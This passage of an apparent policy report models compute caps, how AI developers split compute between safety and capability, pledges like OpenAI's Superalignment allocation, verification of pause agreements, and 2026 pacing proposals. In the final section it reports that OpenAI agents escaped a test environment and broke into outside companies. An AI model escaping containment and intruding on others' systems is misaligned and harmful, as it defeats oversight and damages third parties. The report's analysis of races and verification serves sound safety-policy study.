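A cap on the industry's total works differently, because a developer can still buy more compute as long as another developer gets less. Suppose two developers share 200 units equally, and one outbids the other for 20 more units and uses them for safety. It still has 100 units for capability, but its rival has only 80, so the buyer's chance of winning rises from 50 to 55.6 percent. The rival would ask at least 22 for the units, because losing them reduces its expected prize by that amount.

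The developer still gives something up by doing safety work here, because it could have used the extra 20 units for capability and raised its chance to 60 percent. But it no longer has to fall behind to do that work.

In an open market, the developer with the safety programme would take only some of its 20 extra units from its rival. If neither developer tries to influence the price, the extra demand raises the price from 1 to 1.11, and both cut their capability compute to 90, so the safety work slows the rival too. The chances of winning stay even, but the developer with the safety programme pays 122 for its compute instead of 100, while its rival still pays 100.

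A developer that slows down by giving up compute has no such protection. If it releases 20 of its 100 units and its rival buys them, it has 80 units against 120, and its chance of winning falls to 40 percent. It would do better to keep the 20 units and use them for safety, because its chance would then be 44.4 percent.

Competing developers do trade compute. SpaceX trains its own Grok models and also rents capacity in its Colossus data centres to Anthropic. According to a SpaceX stock market filing quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic agreed to pay \$1.25 billion a month through May 2029. Either side can end the agreements with 90 days' notice, so Anthropic's supply depends partly on a rival's goodwill. Some of the largest developers rent most of their computing capacity from other companies, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

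Organizations outside the race also use much of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the operational total at the end of 2025 and that the five best-resourced frontier developers together probably used less than half. A developer that wants more compute for safety may therefore be able to outbid a bank or a cloud customer without reducing its rivals' supply. This would become harder if the leading developers used a much larger share, as Epoch AI thinks they may within a few years.

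Compute prices are further evidence of this. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, reports that Anthropic attributed the fall in its margin in the third quarter of 2026 mainly to \$5 billion of more expensive short-term compute, which a developer at a hard cap could not have bought at any price. For now, leading developers seem to face a steeply rising price more than a fixed limit, so extra safety work increases their spending as well as slowing them down.

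### Slower research when compute stops growing

The examples so far compare developers at a single moment. In the three-lab model, Gan also uses the difference form but measures the gap between labs in months. A lab that holds back alone can then lose much more under a cap that slows everyone, because the same cut in research delays it longer.

In Gan's baseline, growing compute makes up for part of a slower lab's delay. If compute stays at its starting level, this help disappears. His delay formula then becomes

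$$T = 31.7\,\sqrt{\frac{0.5}{x}} \text{ months},$$

where $x$ is again the share of compute that goes to capability research. A lab that cuts this share from 50 to 25 percent finishes after 44.8 months instead of 31.7. The delay is about 13 months, compared with 4 when compute grows. If its two rivals stay at 50 percent, its chance of the prize falls from 33 to about 16 percent, while with growing compute it would have fallen to 27 percent. (These frozen-compute figures and those in the rest of this sub-section are this reference's own calculations from Gan's formulas.)

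The same pattern holds for smaller increases in the safety share. If a lab raises its share from 5 to 10 percent by taking compute from capability research, it is delayed by 0.6 months and its chance of winning falls by 1 percentage point when compute is growing. When compute is frozen, the delay is 1.7 months and its chance falls by 3 points.

The level at which compute freezes also matters. In the allocation paper, Gan mentions that the same halving of research would cause a 7.5-month delay without compute growth. He keeps the full-speed takeoff at 18 months, which would require compute to freeze at about three times its starting level. The lone lab's chance would then fall to 22 percent.

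These comparisons hold the rivals' choices and the contest sensitivity $\kappa$ fixed. If customers judge a lead relative to the pace of the whole industry, a one-month lead would matter less in a slower race, and $\kappa$ would fall. Rivals might also change their research shares. Whether they speed up or slow down depends on how the value of a month changes, where that value is the hazard removed by one more month of delay.

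| | Compute doubles every six months | Compute frozen at its starting level |
|---|---|---|
| Takeoff with 50% research | 18 months | 31.7 months |
| Catastrophe probability if all labs stay at 50% | 75% | 63% |
| Value of a month at 50% | 8.3% | 4.5% |
| Research share when labs race | 50% | 95% (the maximum) |
| Takeoff when labs race | 18 months | 23 months |
| Catastrophe probability when labs race | 75% | 77% |

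If the labs kept their old research shares, the freeze would make them safer, since they would learn more about safety before reaching the most dangerous stages. But a further month of delay would then remove less danger, and slow progress also means longer exposure to existing models. The value of a month's delay therefore falls by almost half. The racing hurdle stays at 8.3 percent because it depends on the prize, the discount rate and the number of labs. Each lab now gains by speeding up, and even at the maximum research share a month's delay is worth only 6.2 percent.

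In this version of Gan's model, the freeze makes restraint less attractive to a lab in two ways. The same cut in research delays the lab about three times as long, and each month of delay adds less safety. The labs' response cancels the whole safety benefit of the freeze.

The labs can reach 95 percent research only by turning away all their customers, so the size of this response is not a forecast. If safety learning depended on the amount of compute instead of the share, a freeze would slow it, and staying at 50 percent would be less safe than the table suggests.

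### What softens the cost

A hard cap also limits how rivals can respond. In the two-developer example without a cap, a developer that uses 20 units for safety keeps 100 for capability, but a richer rival could raise its capability compute to 150, which would reduce the careful developer's chance of winning to 40 percent. With a cap of 100 on each developer, the same amount of safety work leaves the careful developer with a 44.4 percent chance, and its rival cannot reduce that further by adding compute.

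Some safety work also makes products better, which reduces the speed a developer gives up. If half the compute that a developer moves to safety helps its capability research as much as before, moving 20 of 100 units costs it only 2.6 percentage points instead of 5.6. In the allocation paper, Gan tests a regulator's fixed rule against 13 assumptions about how safety research works. When safety work does not advance capability, the rule does almost as well as one chosen with full knowledge. When it does, the fixed rule can leave the catastrophe probability up to 5.9 percentage points higher than necessary, because the regulator could have demanded more safety for the same sacrifice. (This is at his baseline budget, if customers can use all the compute that capability research frees at the end.)

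A lab can also take compute for safety from what it uses to serve customers. Its capability research then continues as before, so it keeps its place in the race. In Gan's model of a single regulated lab, raising the safety share from 5 to 14.8 percent this way lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 58 percent without delaying any capability. Customers lose services worth 11.5 percent of what they would have received during the takeoff. If the lab does most of the extra safety work early, the same loss to customers lowers the probability to 51 percent, because knowledge gained early protects every later model.

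A constant cut in customers' share of compute reduces their services by the same proportion whether or not total compute grows. But each percentage point taken from capability research sets a lab back 0.32 months if compute is frozen, by this reference's calculation, compared with 0.11 months if it grows. A lab in a capped race would therefore have a stronger reason to take safety compute from customers.

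Gan reaches a different conclusion for a regulator. At his baseline budget, extra safety compute should come from capability research once that research takes more than about 64 percent of all compute. He recommends slowing Anthropic's capability work because paying customers account for so little of its compute spending. His regulator weighs risk against customers' losses, and rivals appear in the model only as a deadline. A company that fears losing the race has a reason this regulator lacks to take the compute from customers instead, though it also needs their revenue.

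Better algorithms also reduce the effect of a compute freeze, since they get more research out of the same chips. If compute were frozen but efficiency gains had the same effect as doubling it every year, halving capability research would delay a lab by about 6 months instead of 13, and its chance of winning the prize would fall to 24 percent instead of 16. The yearly doubling is assumed for this calculation, and Gan's model already includes some improvement in research methods as models become more capable. Developers also find better algorithms by running experiments, which use compute, so a tight cap might slow these gains.

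### How labs divide their compute

Published figures support the idea that research competes with other uses for scarce chips, but they give little information about safety. OpenAI put about three quarters of its compute spending into research and development in 2024 and about half in 2025, according to Epoch AI estimates collected by Gan. The estimate for Anthropic is about 60 percent in 2025. These shares include some safety work, and they measure dollars, so they are only a rough guide to how many chips each kind of work used.

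As Anthropic has been able to buy more compute, most of the additional spending has gone to uses other than serving customers. Its total compute spending rose from \$2.3 billion in the first half of 2025 to \$8.9 billion in the first half of 2026. Spending on serving customers slightly more than doubled, while spending on training, research and internal use rose about fivefold by Tom's Hardware's minimum estimates.

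The safety share is much smaller, at around 4 percent of all Anthropic's compute. This is this report's own rough estimate, based on Anthropic's figure of 6 percent of research and development compute and its spending data, and it combines data from a single week with data from half a year. Anthropic based the 6 percent on best-effort labels, and according to its filing, as quoted by Gan, it plans compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". Nobody could use accounts kept in that way to check whether a developer had given safety the share of compute it promised.

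In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and others called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. In the ratio-form example, suppose each developer has 100 units and both spend 6 on safety. If one developer alone raised this to 33, its chance of winning would fall from 50 to about 42 percent. That is a substantial loss for one company to bear alone, though it would stay in the race.

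### What became of safety pledges

In 2023, OpenAI set up a Superalignment team and pledged 20 percent of the compute it then had to the team's safety work. This pledge is the clearest test of whether a company will voluntarily reserve compute for safety. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reports from interviews with half a dozen people familiar with the team that it never received anything close to that amount. OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it.

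According to the sources, OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and the team's allocation stayed far below the promised level. When the team asked for extra chips between budget meetings, senior managers routinely refused. The company never explained how it would calculate the 20 percent. It might have meant 5 percent a year for four years, or very little at first and most of it in the last year. The shortage prevented the team from pursuing its more ambitious ideas, though the team did publish experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one.

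Estimates of what the team received are less reliable. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, a second-hand summary of a New Yorker investigation, puts the amount at 1 to 2 percent of OpenAI's compute. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions, and it later denied having promised the compute specifically to that team. Counting safety work elsewhere in the company would raise the total.

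This episode fits the shadow-price argument, because managers could not meet every request for chips and gave priority to other uses. It does not show that competition was the cause. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, blamed a culture that put "shiny products" before safety. Several of Kahn's sources said that access to compute got worse after the attempt to remove Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, which left the team without its most influential advocate, Ilya Sutskever. Another source said the problems had existed from the start.

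The pledge should also have become easier to keep over time, because it covered a fixed amount of compute and a company's total usually grows. If the total doubled every year, an amount that began as 20 percent would be only 2.5 percent after three years. Under a hard cap it would remain 20 percent. On these accounts, OpenAI therefore failed to keep its pledge in conditions more favourable than a cap would create.

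Developers have also sometimes given up speed for safety while their rivals remained free to continue. Anthropic delayed training a powerful model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026), and Gan cites the company's statement that it has also delayed releases so that safety measures could keep pace. But Anthropic's compute was growing quickly at the time, so it could hope to make up lost ground, as the slower lab does in Gan's baseline. Anthropic also suggests that its present allocation depends on what other developers do, saying in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it would expect its figures to shift if developers coordinated on the pace of frontier AI.

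## What agreed or enforced safety work gains under a compute cap

Under a hard compute cap, a developer that moves compute to safety on its own usually falls behind. If both developers in a race move the same share of their compute, neither falls behind and both face less risk. The small model below illustrates how much they gain and what the cap contributes. It was made for this report, with formulas chosen to keep the algebra simple.

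### One share for two developers

Two developers each have one unit of compute and can't buy more. They spend shares $f_1$ and $f_2$ on safety and the rest on capability. Either system can cause a disaster, which leaves both developers with nothing, and the race ends safely with probability $(f_1f_2)^{1/4}$. Each developer's chance of winning is its part of their combined capability compute (the ratio form with $m = 1$). The prize is proportional to the square root of their average capability compute, since a more capable system is worth more. The first developer's expected payoff is therefore

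$$u_1 = (f_1f_2)^{1/4}\;\frac{1-f_1}{2-f_1-f_2}\;\sqrt{\frac{2-f_1-f_2}{2}}.$$

To find its best share, take the logarithm and set the derivative to zero:

$$\frac{1}{4f_1} - \frac{1}{1-f_1} + \frac{1}{2(2-f_1-f_2)} = 0.$$

The first term is the gain from a safer race. The other two are the losses from a smaller chance of winning and a smaller prize. In equilibrium both developers choose the same share $f$, so the condition becomes $1/(4f) = 3/(4(1-f))$ and $f$ is 25 percent. A common rule keeps the odds of winning even at any share. Each developer's expected payoff is then $\tfrac12\sqrt{f(1-f)}$, which is highest when $f$ is 50 percent.

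| | First developer's payoff | Second developer's payoff | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose freely (25% each) | 0.217 | 0.217 | 50% |
| Common rule (50% each) | 0.250 | 0.250 | 29% |
| Only the first moves to 50% | 0.188 | 0.282 | 41% |

The developers face a prisoner's dilemma. Both gain 15 percent if they both follow the rule, but a developer that follows it alone loses 13 percent while its rival gains 30 percent. Neither would keep a promise to follow the rule, because a developer whose rival spends half its compute on safety does best by spending only about 26 percent.

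The size of the cap does not change these shares. Halving both developers' compute multiplies every payoff by about 0.71, so the free choice is still 25 percent, the best common share is still 50 percent, and scarcity alone gives these developers no new reason to cooperate. The shares stay the same even if safety depends on the amount of compute spent on it, though halving compute then lowers the chance of a safe race from 50 to 35 percent without the rule and from 71 to 50 percent with it. With other formulas the shares can shift a little, as in the Chicago model example.

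A government that also counted the harm to everyone else would set a share above 50 percent.

### When a safety quota also limits speed

A compute cap changes what an enforced safety rule achieves. If a developer's compute is fixed and can go only to safety or capability work, raising the safety share from 25 to 50 percent requires cutting capability compute by a third. A regulator who enforces the safety share therefore also slows the race, without having to measure its speed.

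This link is much weaker if developers can buy more compute. In the earlier example with a prize of 400 and a price of 1, each developer bought 100 units for capability. If a rule requires 20 units of safety work, each buys 20 more and goes as fast as before. A rule that half of all compute must go to safety has more effect because it doubles the cost of each unit of capability compute, and each developer cuts back to 50 units. But like a tax, this rule only raises the cost. If the prize doubles to 800, both developers return to 100 units for capability and buy another 100 for safety. If each developer's total compute is also capped at 100 units, capability compute can't exceed 50 however large the prize becomes.

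Even under a cap, more safety work need not mean less capability research, because developers can take the compute for safety from customers, as the labs in the three-lab model did. At Anthropic, customers and safety work together account for at most about 31 percent of compute spending, so a safety quota of up to that size could in principle be met without reducing its other research. A rule meant to slow the race would have to limit capability research too. As Gan points out, customers would then get more service from models of a given capability but wait longer for better ones.

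The speed limit is also weaker when safety work improves capability. Suppose half of each developer's safety compute advances capability as much as ordinary research does. A 50 percent safety share then leaves the equivalent of 0.75 units for capability, as much as the unregulated developers in the table spend on it, so the race would be safer but hardly slower.

### Hidden and relabelled compute

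A developer can break a shared rule by relabelling capability work as safety work, or by running chips it never declared. In the small model, a developer that secretly cuts its safety share from 50 to 26 percent raises its payoff from 0.25 to 0.28. If it instead follows the rule with its declared compute but secretly uses another 0.25 units for capability work, its payoff rises to 0.32.

A tighter cap makes the same hidden cluster more valuable. If both developers have one declared unit, 0.25 hidden units raise the cheating developer's chance of winning to 60 percent and its payoff by 27 percent. If both had two declared units, the same 0.25 would raise its chance of winning to only 56 percent and its payoff by 14 percent.

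Whether a developer cheats depends on its chance of getting away with it. Let $C$ be the payoff from complying, $T$ the payoff from successful cheating and $R$ the payoff if the rival finds out in time and both go back to racing. Cheating doesn't pay if the chance of timely discovery is at least

$$q = \frac{T-C}{T-R}.$$

$q$ is 49 percent for relabelling. It is 67 percent for the hidden cluster under the tight cap and 52 percent under the looser one. A tighter cap therefore requires better inspection, at least against a cheat of fixed size.

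If the cap comes from a shortage of electricity everywhere, relabelling is the greater danger, because the owner of a hidden data centre can't easily get power for it. If the cap is only a legal limit and chips and power are available, hidden compute is a much more serious problem.

### What inspectors would have to measure

To enforce a safety share, inspectors have to know how much compute a developer has, how the developer uses it, and whether the safety work is real. The amount of compute is probably the easiest to check. Under Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project for an agreement between the United States and China, each side declares its compute, and inspectors count chips and audit data centres. Training runs take place only in audited clusters, according to *Agreements Have a Clock*.

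Nobody knows how small a data centre must be to escape inspectors. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), an overview of verifying and enforcing international AI agreements, relies on a single analysis to claim that outsiders can detect a facility with the power of 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. The overview acknowledges that this doesn't establish the smallest detectable facility and that researchers haven't studied active concealment closely enough. It also leaves out legal and commercial obstacles, which may become a problem before the technical ones do.

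Measuring what chips are used for requires inspecting individual jobs. When work serves capability and safety equally, Anthropic now counts it as capability research, but a safety quota would give every developer a reason to count it as safety research.

Verifying that safety work is real is even harder, because the amount of compute a developer uses is a poor measure of what it learned. A developer that filled its safety quota with useless experiments would at least use up compute and go slower, but one that relabelled capability research as safety work would not.

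### How long an agreement can hold

An inspection is useful only if the other side can still respond to the findings. *How to Catch a GPU* does not specify that response. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* focuses on it, using a model in which two countries pause capability research and continue safety research.

The follower starts six months behind the leader. It advances through its own research and by copying the leader's methods, which at first accounts for 81 percent of its progress. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to copy, so it needs 12 months to catch up instead of six. The leader can respond in that time if it discovers that the follower is secretly advancing. But compute keeps growing during the pause, so a follower that starts cheating later catches up faster, even if neither country has advanced before then. Catching up takes 8.6 months if the cheating starts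 after one year and 5.7 months if it starts after two.

If inspectors make $m$ findings a month on average and the window is $w$ months, they catch a cheat in time with probability $1 - e^{-mw}$. Putting this into the condition for $q$ gives the monitoring needed to deter cheating:

$$m \ge \frac{1}{w}\ln\frac{T-R}{C-R}.$$

In Gan's example, complying is worth 2.5 to each country, cheating successfully is worth 3.2, and an open race is worth 1. At the start, a 32 percent chance of timely discovery is enough to deter cheating. But a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time, so a government wanting to be safe from a breakout would need far more monitoring.

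Monitoring also costs money, and neither country will pay more than it gains from the agreement. At Gan's baseline cost, an agreement therefore requires a window of at least 6.9 months, which the countries have only until month 18.9. Halving the cost moves that limit to month 31.8, and doubling the cost prevents any agreement. If the leader needs two months to restart its research after a discovery, the limit falls to month 10.9.

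Gan calculates that the risk during a 36-month pause falls by about a third if both countries commit to the same safety research and inspectors verify it. In the game, this reduction makes complying more valuable, so the agreement lasts until month 25.5 instead of month 18.9. The agreement gains this time only if the extra inspection adds no more than 27 percent to the cost of monitoring.

A hard compute cap would have a larger effect, because in Gan's model the time a cheating follower needs to catch up shrinks as compute grows. If both countries' compute stopped growing when the pause began, that time would stay at about 15 months no matter when the follower started cheating (this reference's own calculation from Gan's equations). With the other inputs unchanged, the agreement could then last as long as the planned pause, though better algorithms would still shorten the catch-up time.

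Gan chose the payoffs behind these dates and did not estimate them. The dates also depend on how dangerous a race is. If racing at full speed carries a 25 percent probability of catastrophe, the agreement lasts only 0.1 months at the baseline monitoring cost, because the countries gain too little from it. Gan also assumes that a follower wins something decisive by overtaking a paused leader, even though in his calculation the leader still finishes first after the pause ends. He counts only the monetary cost of monitoring, though he cites Coe and Vaynman's argument that arms control is rare because the openness it needs can endanger a country's security.

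### Who gets how much compute

A cap on the industry's total compute has to be divided among developers. A developer that already has more compute may refuse equal allowances, even if they seem fair. Suppose the two developers in the small model have two units of compute between them, and one has twice as much as the other. If they race, the larger developer's expected payoff is 0.283 and the smaller's is 0.149. If they agreed to a 50 percent safety share and kept their existing compute, their expected payoffs would be 0.333 and 0.167, so both would sign. With equal allowances, the larger developer would expect only 0.25 and would rather race. Both would accept any division that gives the larger developer between about 57 and 70 percent of the compute.

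Equal allowances would also make cheating harder to respond to. In Gan's model, a follower that has as much compute as the leader but is six months behind catches up in 4.4 months. By this reference's calculation, it would take about 5.1 months if compute stopped growing. Both are shorter than the 6.9 months that an agreement needs at the baseline monitoring cost, though halving that cost would be enough to make an agreement workable.

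Allowances in proportion to existing compute avoid both problems, but they protect the companies already ahead and give a newcomer nothing. A government could let developers trade allowances, so that a newcomer could buy some. The safety requirement should then be a share of all the compute a developer holds. If it were a fixed amount for each developer, one that bought more compute could use all of the extra to go faster.

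### Sharing technology with the laggard

A leader may also be able to give a laggard a reason to stay out of the race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper, models a deal in which the laggard gives up its own research and the leader shares older discoveries in return. In the model, two states build up knowledge through research that may also cause accidents that harm both. At some unknown level of knowledge, one of them reaches a transformative AI that gives it a lasting advantage.

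Under the deal, the leader gives the laggard one older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap between them stays the same. The leader is sure to finish first, the laggard gets new technology without paying for research, and both have fewer accidents. If either side breaks the deal, both start racing.

When the stakes are high and everyday AI advances are fairly valuable, the deal works only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, it works when the laggard is two discoveries behind. A laggard only one behind would rather try to win, and a leader three or more ahead sees too little threat to share anything. If losing the race were less damaging, the leader in this example would never share, so higher stakes make the deal possible.

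Paying the laggard to stay out of the race often fails where sharing succeeds. The leader gets further ahead while it pays, until it no longer needs to pay, and a laggard that foresees this won't agree. If the leader instead made a single large payment, the laggard could take the money and race anyway. Sharing keeps the gap constant, so the laggard can always threaten to return to the race.

For some parameter values, the deal holds even if the leader can't tell whether the laggard is secretly doing research. This happens, for instance, when transformative AI is probably far off or accidents would do a lot of damage. A laggard that can't see the leader's discoveries can instead ask to be given one at fixed intervals.

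Stafford and Trager compare the deal with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which nuclear powers offered civilian technology to states that gave up nuclear weapons. Only nine states have such weapons, though about 40 could build them. Historians disagree about whether the treaty was meant as such an exchange, and some studies find that states receiving civilian nuclear help are more likely to seek weapons.

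Stafford and Trager's model doesn't include compute. If a cap slowed discoveries, it could favour payments over sharing, because payments fail mainly when the gap grows quickly. This is an inference from the paper's conditions, and the paper doesn't test it.

### When states prefer a moratorium

Governments may not need a deal if they fear disaster enough. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues give each of two states a choice between racing, with a 15 percent risk of disaster if it wins, and pausing, with no risk. Let $C$ now be the cost of a disaster, measured against a safe win worth 1. A state whose rival pauses will pause too if

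$$C \ge \frac{W}{0.15}\,(1-e^{-B})(1-P) - 1,$$

and a state whose rival races will pause anyway if

$$C \ge \frac{0.85\,W}{0.15}\,(e^{B}-1)(1-P) - 1.$$

Here $P$ is the state's chance of winning if both choose the same policy, and $W$ is the winner's advantage. The speed gained by racing is $B = 0.15/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is technological uncertainty. The table applies the formulas to two evenly matched states, and the arithmetic is this reference's own.

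| | Mutual pause is stable if $C$ is above | Mutual racing is stable if $C$ is below |
|---|---|---|
| $W = 1$, $\sigma = 0.1$ | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| $W = 1$, $\sigma = 0.2$ | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| $W = 0.7$, $\sigma = 0.1$ | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Between the two values, each state pauses only if it trusts the other to pause too. A smaller advantage for the winner or more uncertainty makes a pause easier to reach.

The outcome changes when one state has a clear lead. Suppose one state would win 88 percent of the time if both chose the same policy, with $W = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.1$. For $C$ between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the other state races to overtake it. Above 3.6, both pause without needing to trust each other. If equal compute allowances brought the two states level, a mutual pause would become possible at a lower $C$, but it would depend on trust until $C$ reached 8.9.

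Under the model's "moratorium", a state that pauses can still win the race and receive the full value of superintelligence, with no risk. This is closer to a rule of complete safety than to a ban under which nobody gets the prize, which states would value less. Roussel and colleagues also argue that states increasingly perceive the danger, but much of their evidence consists of polls and statements by researchers. A government may hear these views and still judge $C$ to be low.

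Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, is less hopeful. In his basic game between the United States and China, mutual cooperation brings the most growth, but each side does better by sabotaging the other. Repeating the game makes matters worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when he adds cumulative risks such as misuse and misalignment.

### What the 2026 proposals would bind

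In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into at least two outside companies. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, then said the industry "may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

A week after that disclosure, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It had more than 1,200 signatures at first (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*) and 1,324 when Willison (2026) wrote about it. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier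 Lab Employee Open Letter* that they are asking to prepare for later coordination, not for a slower pace now.

Amodei went further in September, in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

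| Proposal | Would it bind pace? | Would it bind safety effort? |
|---|---|---|
| July open letter | No, it asks for the tools to do so | No |
| Amodei's outside evaluators | No | No, but they could reveal cheating |
| Amodei's industry and global coordination | Yes, if the parties agree on terms | Only if the terms include it |
| AI Futures Project's cap on each company's estimated risk | Only if a company slows down to meet it | Only if a company does more safety work to meet it |
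| Plan A | Yes, with a pause from 2035 to 2040 | Partly, through verification; Gan suggests adding matched safety research |

Like the White House Accord's audits, the evaluators would leave each company free to choose its speed.

A common pace raises a problem in competition law. In the small model, the two developers jointly cut capability compute by a third and both earn more, as a cartel does when it restricts output, but their cut also lowers the risk of disaster from 50 to 29 percent. According to Gan, guidance from the US Department of Justice applies a "rule of reason" to qualifying research ventures and safety standards, which means weighing their benefits against the harm to competition. His model has no prices, so it can't show whether customers would gain overall. A government rule would avoid some of the legal risk of a private agreement, though it could still protect the largest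 companies.

The most common objection concerns foreign rivals. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* quotes a warning from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, that if the United States stopped alone it would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Gan's calculations in *Agreements Have a Clock* give this objection some support, depending on the terms of the pause. In these calculations, the global risk of catastrophe is 80 percent if both countries race. A 12-month pause by the leader alone lowers it to 29 percent, almost as low as the 27 percent under a mutual pause. But a longer pause by the leader alone would let the follower overtake, so the leader needs an agreement to pause for longer. A mutual pause of 24 months lowers the risk to 7 percent.

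Domestic rules that last throughout the takeoff can raise or lower the global risk. If the leader's government caps risk in a way that slows its companies mainly near the end of the takeoff, the follower can catch up while both have dangerous systems, and the global risk rises to 97 percent. If the government instead holds capability research to 5 percent of compute and safety to 25 percent from the start, the leader stays ahead and the risk falls to 41 percent.

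All these figures assume that the danger ends everywhere as soon as one country finishes. If the follower's systems remain dangerous until it finishes too, the 24-month mutual pause leaves a risk of 79 percent instead of 7.
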